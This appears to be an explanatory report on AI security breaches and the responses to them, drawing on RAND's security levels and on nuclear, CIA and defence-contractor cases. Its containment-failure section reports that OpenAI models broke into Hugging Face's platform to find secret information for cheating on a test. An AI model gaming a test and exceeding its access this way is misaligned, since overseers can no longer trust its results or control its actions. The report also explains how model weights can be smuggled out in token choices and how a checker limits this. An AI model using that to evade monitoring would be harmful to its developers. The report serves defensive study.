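# Security breaches in AI development: whether they lead to hardening, sanctions or development pauses

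## AI security breaches and the five ways of responding to them

An AI security breach occurs when an outsider, an employee or an AI system gets past the controls a developer has put around its models, methods or computers. Other industries had similar breaches long before AI companies did. Spies took nuclear weapon designs in the 1940s, and thieves have since taken files from defence contractors, chipmakers and software firms. Some victims tightened their security, some pursued the thief, some stopped work, some sped it up, and some did nothing that an outsider could see.

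The companies that build frontier models (models at or near the highest capability available at the time) and their governments now face the same choice. Some people expect that a serious theft would frighten a government into slowing AI development. Others expect that the government would accelerate it, because a rival would suddenly have caught up. Most of the evidence for either prediction comes from how victims of past breaches behaved.

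### What there is to steal

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, explained why someone would steal weights in its study of how to protect them. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that rate, $78 million buys more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These prices are from 2024, but stealing the weights still avoids the cost of training.

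A company that runs its own model can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can't supervise a thief who runs a stolen copy. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos explains that users who hold a model's published weights can bypass its safeguards, which become "effectively meaningless". The same would be true of stolen weights. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on how well the US government could detect and respond to AI threats, includes a scenario in which a foreign state steals the weights of a very powerful model from an American developer.

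Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training models better or more cheaply, are harder to guard than model weights. Frontier weights fill terabytes, so moving them leaves traces. A model's architecture (its structure before training) is small enough, RAND noted, to leave "in the mind of an engineer", and many more employees need to know it. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, former OpenAI staff complained that anybody with access to the company's code could see the technical details behind many of its projects. Someone who steals methods still has to find the chips and the data, but the methods also help with the next model, while stolen weights become outdated.

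Training data is usually less valuable to a thief, because much of it comes from the public web or commercial sellers and was never under the developer's exclusive control. Access to a running model, by contrast, has a market. A thief who uses someone else's account can stay anonymous and avoid paying for the computing, without risking their own account.

### Four kinds of breach

The classic AI security breach is the theft of model weights or secrets. Copying data out of a protected system without permission is called exfiltration, but a thief may not need a computer. In October 2026, US federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, and prosecutors charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, a Saudi royal had been trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. A court has yet to test these accusations.

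Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. Developers routinely do this lawfully, but it becomes a breach when someone does it against the provider's terms, usually at large scale and through paid accounts or accounts opened under false names. The copier does not access the original model's weights. US companies have complained to the authorities about such copying (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). Buying other people's conversations with a model may be harder to stop than direct querying.

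In unauthorised use of a restricted model, an outsider uses a stolen password or key to access a system that the developer had reserved for chosen customers, without taking the model itself. The best-documented examples concern ordinary models, not restricted ones, but the method would be the same. Security researchers call it LLMjacking, after large language models. Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) reports that Google's incident responders saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day at some victims. The security firm Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and attackers sent it their whole set of instructions. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that these instructions directed the hijacked model to find new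 targets, steal databases and install software that mines cryptocurrency, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human.

A containment failure is an incident in which a developer's own AI system acts outside the environment the developer built to hold it. The best-known case became public when Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into the company's platform for sharing models and datasets. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the break-in, which it said they did to find secret information for cheating on a test (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #78*, 2026).

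In the other three kinds of breach, the developer's work needs protecting from whoever took it or got into it, but in a containment failure the work itself is the danger. This changes what each response can achieve. Stopping work after a theft leaves the stolen copy running and gives the thief time to catch up, while stopping after a containment failure switches off the source of the harm. One would therefore expect, before looking at any cases, that pauses follow containment failures more readily than thefts. There is also no foreign thief to punish after a containment failure, so a government that wants to hold someone responsible can punish only the developer.

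Outside attacks and containment failures can overlap. Hugging Face suffered an ordinary intrusion by an outside attacker, and the same event was a containment failure only for OpenAI. A model that copied its own weights to an outside server would be both a theft and a containment failure. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda drawn from interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts, lists attacks by AI systems on their own host infrastructure as a threat that needs separate study.

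### Has anyone stolen a frontier model's weights?

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though it noted reports of other breaches at AI companies. The report is an assessment by over 100 experts, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.

RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly. Its footnote cites press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. This is consistent with the statement above only if a leak by someone who already has a copy does not count as theft. That distinction seems fair, but a reader who cares only about whether the file got out would count such leaks too.

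One incident since then comes close. Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two intrusions in October 2026. On 9 November it confirmed that for a limited set of accounts the damage extended to "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the company's bulletin, specifies unfinished model weights. The models belonged to customers, and nothing public suggests that any of them was a frontier model. The intruders appear to have wanted access that they could resell. The incident casts doubt on the claim that nobody has ever stolen model weights, but the narrower claim about frontier models still stood in early December 2026.

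The absence of a known case is much better evidence about criminals than about intelligence services, because criminals tend to sell or publish what they take, while intelligence services have every reason to keep quiet. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### RAND's five security levels

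RAND also created the scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that most discussions of the subject now use. Each level describes the kind of attacker that a system can probably keep away from its weights.

| Level | Attacker | Who that includes | Some of what the level requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
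| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Individual professional hackers, capable groups with other priorities | Weights on servers only, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Copy-resistant software between staff and weights, two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Leading cyber institutions in their standard operations | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations they can run over 100 times a year | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on output, four layers |
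| SL5 | The same institutions in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

Each level includes everything below it. The gap between SL2 and SL3 is important because SL2 does not account for insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks for a system at that level. The definitions also make weaker claims at the higher levels. RAND defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top state operations. In 2024 it judged that SL5 could not be achieved at the time and would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the rest. Some thought SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

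Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* cites a December 2026 Financial Times report that puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's security at or just below SL3. That assessment relies on two people's accounts, without independent confirmation.

The scale measures only resistance to the theft or copying of weights. A company could reach SL4 and still lose its training methods to a departing engineer. RAND also did not include the developer's own models among the attackers.

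### Five responses, and who can order them

Hardening means lasting changes to technology, staff rules or organisation that make another breach less likely. A company can order it alone, and usually does so first. Fireworks, for instance, replaced the affected credentials, removed excess privileges and narrowed the paths through its network. The narrower paths count as hardening if they last, but replacing stolen credentials is only cleanup. A government can also require hardening by law or contract, and an ally can make it a condition of sharing secrets. Gekker and colleagues argue that threats from nation-states exceed what any single company can handle, so a company probably needs the state's help at the upper security levels.

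Sanctions are state measures that cut a named person, company or country off from trade, technology or finance. For example, the US Commerce Department's Entity List names parties to whom nobody may export controlled goods without a licence. Prosecutions belong with sanctions because both target the culprit and only a government can order them, though a breached company can call the police, sue or close accounts. Allies can add their own sanctions, which matters when the thief can buy the same goods elsewhere. People interviewed by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy for deterring state theft and sabotage as the most important priority.

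A pause is a deliberate, temporary stop to development, testing or release. If nobody intends to resume, it is a cancellation. The company can order a pause immediately, while a government needs a law, a court order or control of the funding. An ally can suspend joint work but cannot halt the victim's own programme.

Acceleration, the opposite of a pause, means speeding up development because the breach has shortened the victim's lead. It can involve more money, more staff, earlier deadlines or fewer checks. Companies and governments can both order it, and allies can pool their efforts. It can still coexist with a pause, for example if a company halts one training run while its government pays for more data centres.

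In the remaining cases there is no visible response, which can happen without anyone ordering it. The victim may not know about the breach, may not care, or may keep quiet on purpose, perhaps to protect the source that revealed the theft.

A single breach can lead to several of these responses at once, ordered by different people. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI hardened its systems by adding mechanisms for stopping dangerous tasks and a round-the-clock response system. Inc. Russia reported that California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, citing at least 80 incidents and asking the court to impose changes in how the company tests its models. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety. Although a civil suit is not strictly a prosecution, it serves the same purpose, and here the state brought it against the developer.

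### When a reaction counts as a response

A reaction counts as a response to a breach only if documents or credible testimony link the two, because companies often change their security, schedules and staffing for other reasons. To count as a pause, work must also have actually stopped. An announcement or a call for a pause is not enough.

The rule excludes some examples that appear to fit. In August 2026 a senior OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one of The Indian Express' sources. The arrest over the hidden recorder came two months later, and the July intrusion is at least as likely a cause of the move. Without testimony linking the move to either incident, it counts as a response to neither. Press reports also described a delay to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra model, but OpenAI has not confirmed any connection with the security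 incidents, so the delay does not count as a pause. Fireworks temporarily switched off some services, including customers' dataset uploads and downloads, and the link to the breach is explicit. But it went on training models in a more isolated environment, so the shutdown counts as a security measure and not a pause in development.

The rule misses whatever a victim did in secret, so it inflates the number of cases with no visible response. This distortion is probably largest for the most recent breaches, where the evidence comes from company statements and unnamed sources, and smallest for the early nuclear cases, where historians have had decades to study the archives.

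## How a theft is discovered, attributed and made public

Before anyone can respond to a theft, someone has to notice it, work out who did it and tell the people with the power to act. The public usually learns last, if at all. This process can stop at any step, and if it stops early, outsiders see no sign of the theft.

Three cases show what takes up the time before a theft becomes public. Theodore Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. A CIA employee copied the agency's hacking tools, which WikiLeaks, a site for leaked documents, later publicised under the name "Vault 7". A hacker got into a forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work.

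| | Hall | Vault 7 | OpenAI forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | From October 1944 | Spring 2016 | Early 2023 |
| Victim knew by | January 1950 | March 2017 | April 2023 |
| Culprit | Named in a decrypted cable, January 1950 | Suspect named publicly in 2018 | No public name |
| Public knew by | July 1995 | March 2017 | July 2024 |

### Noticing the copy

A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the victim has to catch the copying or recognise the copy when it turns up somewhere.

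The CIA learned that its data had been stolen only when a copy turned up. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called the theft the largest data loss in the agency's history and concluded that an employee had taken the data in spring 2016 from the network where the agency built its cyber tools. Nobody monitored what users did on that network. Staff shared administrator passwords, and there were no effective controls on copying files to removable drives. Even so, the network met every security requirement the agency had at the time.

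The CIA did not learn of the theft until WikiLeaks announced it on 7 March 2017, about a year after it happened. The investigators wrote that if the thief had worked for a foreign state and published nothing, the agency "might still be unaware of the loss". They added that the same would be true of the vast majority of data on similar CIA systems.

Weak monitoring also left the agency unable to tell how much it had lost. The investigators put the amount between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. They judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have a folder called "Gold", which held the finished versions of the tools, partly because it had published older versions that were harder to exploit. Investigators can make this kind of inference only when stolen material is published.

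Los Alamos had a harder problem, because a physicist could remember much of the important information. The US Army revoked Hall's security clearance in June 1946 after finding left-wing publications sent to him at the laboratory and a letter in which his sister-in-law joked about his work on something that "goes up with a big bang". It had no idea that he was a spy, and he left with an honourable discharge.

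### Noticing stolen weights

Frontier weights are large, which makes their theft easier to detect than the theft of secrets a physicist has memorized. Size was another reason the CIA's investigators thought the Gold folder was safe, since it held several terabytes and was harder to export. If someone is monitoring the traffic, a server that normally sends text should stand out when it suddenly sends terabytes. A developer can also limit how much data leaves.

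A thief who took the weights slowly could avoid triggering such alarms. Companies that serve models often send customers hundreds of gigabytes a day, and someone who controlled the server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer might detect this.

The trick works because a language model chooses each token partly at random. If "big" and "large" would both fit in a sentence, the attacker can make the server choose "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. An accomplice posing as a customer gets a normal-looking reply and recovers the hidden bits from it.

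The defence relies on the seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its random numbers. Given the same model, prompt and seed, an uncompromised server should give almost the same reply every time. The developer keeps a log of prompts, replies and seeds, and a separate server reruns a random sample to see whether the replies match. Checking takes less computation than generating, because the second server can process a finished reply in a single pass instead of producing it token by token.

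If 1% of messages carry hidden data, a random sample of only 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one. One odd message proves little, however. The developer would have to check 12,460 messages for the same chance of including at least 100 that carry hidden data.

The checking server's output never matches the original perfectly, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and that order changes with how busy the server is. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens could have come out differently in an honest run. The checking server therefore estimates how likely an honest run was to produce each token and flags the unlikely ones.

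An attacker who wants to avoid being flagged can choose only among tokens the checker would accept. If it would accept *n* tokens at a position, the attacker can send at most log₂ *n* bits there, which is zero when *n* is 1 and one when *n* is 2. The sum of these limits over a whole reply caps the leak, however the attacker encodes the data. For example, if the checker accepted two tokens at 2% of positions and only one everywhere else, the cap would average 0.02 bits per token. Rinberg and colleagues call this a simplified picture, since an attacker might find prompts that produce many more positions where the checker accepts at least two tokens.

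Tests of the method covered four openly available models with 3 to 30 billion parameters and used 500 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations. It worked best on the largest model, where an attacker could leak less than 0.5% of what an unchecked server could send. At that rate, a thief would need more than 200 days instead of about one to copy a one-terabyte model from a service that sends one terabyte a day, and by then the model might no longer be worth stealing.

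These figures are upper limits calculated from honest traffic. The experiments did not test the checker against a working attack, and they used models far smaller than frontier models. The paper also gives inconsistent false-alarm rates, below 1% in its abstract and 0.01% in its introduction. A hundredfold difference could determine whether the system is usable for a security team that has to follow up the flags.

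The method also rests on strong assumptions:

- The attacker controls the server that runs the model but cannot tamper with the checking server.
- The logs are complete, and nobody can alter them.
- The attacker cannot predict which replies the developer will check.
- The attacker has no other way out, such as an employee's laptop or a stolen disk.
- The attacker cannot influence the randomness, because choosing seeds would itself be a way to send data.

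The last of these comes from an appendix and conflicts with the main text, which allows outside attackers to choose the seeds. The assumption about other ways out matters more in practice, because it excludes an insider who copies files directly, as in Vault 7. Rinberg and colleagues accept that their scheme isn't enough on its own. They also treat a flag as a reason to investigate rather than proof of theft, because an ordinary software bug can trigger one.

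### Working out who did it

A company can improve its security without knowing who stole from it, but a government has to identify the culprit before it can prosecute or impose sanctions, and sometimes it can't act even then.

In January 1950, US Army codebreakers working on the secret Venona project decrypted a wartime Soviet cable that named Hall and his friend Saville Sax, who had carried messages for him. The FBI questioned Hall in March 1951 but never charged him. According to the FBI and the Justice Department, the cable was the only evidence against him, and using it in court would have revealed to the Soviets that the US had broken their supposedly unbreakable code. Alan Belmont, the FBI's third-ranking official, also thought that a court would reject the cable as hearsay. Klaus Fuchs, another spy at Los Alamos, confessed, which gave prosecutors evidence they could use openly.

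Hall became a biophysicist and moved to Cambridge in 1962. The public learned about him in July 1995, when the US government released the cables, more than 45 years after the codebreakers had found his name. He died in Cambridge in 1999.

Protecting the source may not have been the only reason Hall was not prosecuted. The journalist Dave Lindorff, who obtained Hall's FBI file, argues that the head of the Air Force's investigations office obstructed the FBI's pursuit of Hall. He believes the motive was to keep Hall's brother Edward, the Air Force's leading missile expert, whom it might have had to dismiss if Hall were arrested. The file's correspondence shows the obstruction, but the motive is Lindorff's inference. Both explanations could be true, but if Lindorff is right, Hall might have escaped prosecution even with better evidence against him.

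If an intelligence agency intercepted messages showing that a foreign laboratory was running stolen weights, it could quietly warn the developer, who could then tighten security. A public accusation or a trial would probably be harder, because the agency would have to reveal how it knew or find other evidence.

The Vault 7 investigators had concluded by October 2017 that the thief was an employee, but shared passwords and missing logs make it hard to connect an action on a network to one person. They also admitted that the CIA had failed to act on warning signs, partly because its medical, personnel, security and counterintelligence offices did not pool what they knew. In 2018 the authorities identified a former employee, Joshua Schulte, as the suspect. TechRadar's *The WikiLeaks breach might just have done the CIA a favor* recounts that the jury at his trial could not agree on the most serious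 charges. A second jury convicted him in 2022.

### Whom OpenAI told

The fullest account of the OpenAI intrusion is The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report. The hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from forum discussions but did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. The article does not explain how OpenAI discovered the intrusion. Other outlets, including Fortune (2024), repeated the story, but their accounts rely on the same two anonymous sources.

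OpenAI executives told staff about the theft at a company meeting in April 2023. They also informed the board, according to *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024). They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The public learned of the theft about 15 months after the staff did.

According to the sources, the executives saw no need to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also saw no danger to the country's security, since they took the hacker for a private person and knew of no link to another state.

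Some OpenAI employees were more worried. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop China's government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. He said the company told him it was for leaking other information, but that the real motive was political. An OpenAI spokesperson said his security concerns had not led to his departure and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

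The first reason makes sense for a privacy breach, but a rival who wants to copy a model does not need customer data. The second holds only if OpenAI was right about what kind of hacker it was dealing with. By not telling the FBI, the company gave up the chance to have people with intelligence on foreign hackers check that belief.

However, the hacker had not taken any weights, and others shared OpenAI's view that the models of the time posed little danger. Daniela Amodei, the president of its competitor Anthropic, told the New York Times in June 2024 that her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful in someone else's hands. That argument has weakened as models have become more capable.

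### What developers must report

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires developers of frontier models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The definition of an incident covers unauthorised access to the weights, modification of them and exfiltration, but only if the event "results in death or bodily injury". A company that loses its weights to a foreign intelligence service therefore does not have to report the theft under this clause until someone is killed or injured as a result. Another clause also applies only after harm has happened. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1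 billion in damage, from a single incident.

Developers must also warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This rule doesn't seem to close the gap because, on a plain reading, it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. The definition of those incidents also leaves out algorithmic secrets, so OpenAI would not have had to report the 2023 intrusion even if this law had existed then.

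An earlier text of New York's RAISE Act had a broader rule. According to Mondaq, a legal commentary site, unauthorised access to weights could count as an incident if it suggested that the model could cause critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. The amending bill introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) in January replaced this with California's wording about death or bodily injury.

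Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendment to New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the bill, the report goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the 72 hours start once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The final act also includes a 24-hour rule for imminent danger, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York will therefore receive reports sooner than California, but the deadlines won't apply to a theft that falls outside the act's definition of an incident.

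The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to covering a theft with no visible effects. It treats the exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach even if no one is injured, and gives companies five days to report it to the EU's AI Office. The code is voluntary and applies only to companies that have signed it.

A report to a state office may not reach the public, or even the federal government. California's officials can decide whether to pass reports on to federal agencies, and New York's will have similar discretion. Both states exempt the reports from public-records requests. California will publish anonymised, combined information every year from January 2027, and the New York bill requires the same from January 2028.

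More detail may come out in court, as it did with Vault 7. Senator Ron Wyden's office says in *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report* that he got a redacted excerpt of the CIA's findings from the Justice Department after lawyers introduced it as evidence in a trial over the stolen tools. He received it in 2020, nearly three years after the investigators finished their report.

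## Security hardening after breaches in government and defence

A breach leads to lasting security only if someone investigates it and someone with authority accepts the findings. Someone then has to write new rules, pay for them and check that people follow them. American agencies and companies have usually managed the early steps, but they have had much more trouble with checking.

### Twenty-five years of warnings at the weapons laboratories

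In June 1995 an informant handed CIA officers in Taiwan a Chinese document with classified details of American nuclear warheads, including the W-88, which the US Navy carries on submarine missiles. The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, independently came to suspect a theft that year while studying Chinese nuclear tests. The suspected theft of the W-88 data took place between 1984 and 1992.

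The FBI opened a criminal investigation in May 1996 but put only one or two agents on it. President Clinton heard about the problem in July 1997. In February 1998 he ordered the laboratories to tighten security and the department to strengthen its counterintelligence.

On 6 March 1999, the New York Times reported that China had stolen nuclear secrets from Los Alamos. Twelve days later, President Clinton asked Warren Rudman, a former senator who chaired the president's intelligence advisory board, to investigate. The Arms Control Association's *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst* (1999) reprints his panel's findings that reports had identified the same security weaknesses for more than 25 years and that the Department of Energy had never fixed them for long.

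In 1986 inspectors warned that a user at one weapons laboratory could move a classified file into the open part of the computer system without anyone noticing. In April 1999 Energy Secretary Bill Richardson confirmed that classified weapons codes at Los Alamos had ended up on an unclassified system.

The department had spent heavily on security before, but mostly to guard against terrorism. After a 1983 report on that threat, it roughly doubled its security budget over five years and bought guard towers, vehicle barriers and helicopters. Rudman's panel pointed out that a foreign agent could probably apply for a pass and start a conversation instead of forcing his way in. Between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s, the number of visitors from sensitive countries to the main weapons laboratories rose from 500 a year to more than 1,600. In 1997 the department spent only $2.3 million of its $3.7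 million counterintelligence budget.

Reforms also tended to end when the person who had ordered them left. A task force under one Energy Secretary drew up changes in December 1990, but they lapsed when a new administration arrived two years later. A deputy secretary drew up more changes in 1996, and the department dropped them after he left. The department had nine secretaries in 22 years, and the panel thought its officials had learned to defeat reform by waiting. Officials even tried to delay Clinton's 1998 directive, which the panel had never seen an agency do with a presidential order on security.

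### What the 1999 scandal changed

The FBI's main suspect was Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos. The department fired him two days after the New York Times story. Investigators then discovered that he had copied weapons codes to an unsecured computer and to tapes, and in December 1999 prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling classified information. They never charged him with giving anything to China. Lee spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before he pleaded guilty to one count in September 2000. Prosecutors dropped the others, and the judge apologised to him for how the government had treated him.

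In April 1999 US Energy Secretary Bill Richardson stopped classified computing at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia for about two weeks, while staff had security training and closed the easiest routes between classified and unclassified systems. The order interrupted the work of weapons designers, who need those computers for simulations, but its only purpose was to fix security.

On 25 May 1999 a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox published its report on Chinese espionage, which all nine members had approved. The Cox Report alleged that China had stolen design information on seven American warheads. Congress turned more than two dozen of its recommendations into law. In October Congress also created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the Energy Department, close to what Rudman's panel had proposed. The agency opened in March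 2000.

The law came more than four years after the CIA received the document but only seven months after the newspaper story, so publicity seems to have done more to bring about the law than knowledge of the suspected theft did.

The same law required polygraph tests for staff with access to the most sensitive programmes. In 2002, a committee of the US National Academies explained why such tests work badly for screening. In its example, 10 out of 10,000 employees are spies and examiners set the test to catch 8 of them. Even if the test were more accurate than the committee thought likely, it would also flag about 1,600 loyal employees, so only about one in 200 people who failed would be a spy. The department scaled back its screening in 2006.

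### Whether China had stolen the designs

In December 1999 a group of scientists at Stanford University called the Cox Report's language inflammatory and some of its facts wrong. For example, the report claimed that no country had deployed a neutron bomb, when the United States had already built and stockpiled them. One of the group, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, thought it extremely improbable that a country could copy a specific design from partial information without the drawings, but he found it plausible that China had used the basic ideas to improve its own designs.

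US intelligence agencies were also more cautious than the committee. They concluded that China had obtained design "concepts", but they did not know whether it had any blueprints. Los Alamos scientists later re-examined the informant's document and found fairly basic specifications, useful to makers of re-entry vehicles (the shells that carry warheads back through the atmosphere) but not to weapons designers. In a 2025 technical history of China's nuclear programme, Hui Zhang found that Chinese scientists had mastered one of the main ideas years before the alleged theft.

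Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the evidence for the CIA, supported the main allegation, that stolen information had helped China develop its weapons. Rudman's panel agreed with his review but thought politicians had exaggerated. The panel found the evidence about who had taken what plausible but not conclusive.

This dispute matters a great deal for punishment, as Lee's treatment showed, but less for hardening. The case for better security at the laboratories rested on decades of inspections and would have stood even if China had stolen nothing.

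### What the laboratories gained, and what it cost them

Richardson quickly assured Americans that their nuclear secrets were safe. Rudman publicly disagreed, saying that somebody could still copy classified files to a disk "and walk out the door" (Los Angeles Times, 1999). Users were still telling his panel about gaps in the networks just weeks before it reported (Nextgov, *Report berates DOE lab security*, 1999).

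In the spring of 2000, two hard drives containing nuclear secrets went missing at Los Alamos and later reappeared. In Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000), Rudman complained that the Department of Energy had done little about his panel's recommendations. Los Alamos halted most of its work in 2004 because disks seemed to be missing. In 2006, police on a drug raid found classified laboratory documents in a contractor employee's home.

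These incidents don't prove that the reforms failed, because nobody knows how many other incidents the reforms prevented, and stricter accounting makes a missing disk easier to notice. But an outside panel set up by Congress concluded in 2014 that the NNSA reform had not produced the effective agency Congress intended.

The evidence on whether tighter security harmed the laboratories is mostly testimony. Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton, two former members of Congress who reviewed the hard-drive incident, found in September 2000 that morale and productivity at Los Alamos had been devastated. They blamed the Wen Ho Lee case, the hard-drive investigation and a wildfire that had burned part of the town, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from the security measures. Asian American academics organised a boycott of laboratory jobs in protest at Lee's treatment. In 2002 a commission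 on science and security at the department warned that the department's policies risked undermining its security as well as its science.

### The F-35 theft and the contract clause

The government owned the laboratories, but when data is stolen from private contractors, the government has to change the behaviour of tens of thousands of companies.

In April 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the F-35 fighter, partly through contractors' networks. A separate case gave the public more detail about how such thefts worked. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who ran an aviation company with an office in Canada, helped two hackers in China steal data on the C-17 transport aircraft and the F-22 and F-35 fighters. He told them which people and companies to target and which files to take, and he translated some of the files. The hackers claimed to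 have taken 630,000 files on the C-17 alone. Canadian police arrested Su in June 2014, and he pleaded guilty in a US court in March 2016.

In November 2013 the Pentagon added a clause to its contracts that required companies to protect unclassified technical information and to report intrusions. It expanded the clause in 2015 and gave contractors until the end of 2017 to adopt 110 security controls from a government standard, NIST SP 800-171, with companies vouching for their own compliance.

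That did not stop the thefts. In January and February 2018, just after the deadline, hackers whom US officials linked to China took 614 gigabytes of data from a Navy contractor, including material on a secret anti-ship missile. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors were not consistently using the controls they had promised, even basic ones such as multifactor login.

### Certification, and its suspension

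The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which would require contractors to prove their security before winning certain contracts. HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) traces its history. The 2020 version had five levels and relied on outside assessors. The Biden administration reviewed it in 2021, cut the levels to three and let many more companies assess themselves. The programme was then largely on hold until late 2024 while officials wrote the regulations.

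The final contracting rule came in September 2025, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). CMMC began to appear in contract solicitations on 10 November 2025, the date given in EDUCAUSE's *DFARS Changes to Integrate CMMC Requirements Effective November 10* (2025). The schedule had four phases:

- From November 2025, contractors would assess themselves.
- From November 2026, outside assessors would certify many of the companies that handle sensitive unclassified information.
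- From 2027, government assessors would certify the most sensitive work.
- From 2028, the rules would cover all applicable contracts.

On 13 July 2026, four months before the second phase of CMMC was due to start, the Pentagon suspended it and told contracting officers to remove outside assessments from existing solicitations and contracts. About 80,000 companies had been expected to need this phase, according to *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026).

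The Pentagon suspended the CMMC Phase 2 requirements mainly because of cost. The Small Business Administration estimated that certification by an outside assessor could cost a small firm about $593,800, and self-assessment about $388,600 (Troutman Pepper Locke, *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day*, 2026). There were also too few assessors. Officials argued that the scheme was driving innovative companies out of defence work and would delay new weapons (MeriTalk, *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*, 2026). In effect, the Pentagon accepted less assurance about security to get technology faster.

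The estimates look high for the smallest firms. According to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, one five-person company was quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, assessment and repairs, which is still nearly $40,000 per employee. Its chief executive supported the security standard but told Congress in November 2026 that the real problem was careless labelling. When the government marks a whole package of drawings as sensitive because of a few details, the supplier has to secure everything that touches it.

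By early September the Pentagon had received over 1,100 responses from industry, and more than half supported the suspension (SC Media, *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback*, 2026). The responses came from the companies that would have had to pay. In late October a task force proposed short- and medium-term changes (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026), but the suspension was still in force at the November hearing.

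The delay depends on which step one counts:

| Step | Time since the F-35 report of April 2009 |
|---|---|
| Contract clause, November 2013 | 4 years 7 months |
| Deadline for the 110 controls, December 2017 | 8 years 8 months |
| CMMC self-assessments in contracts, November 2025 | 16 years 7 months |
| General requirement for outside certification | Not in force after more than 17 years |

Later thefts also pushed the Pentagon towards CMMC, so the whole period can't fairly be treated as a reaction to one breach. But CMMC still took more than seven and a half years to reach contracts after the Navy contractor's loss in early 2018.

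### What contractors do without outside checks

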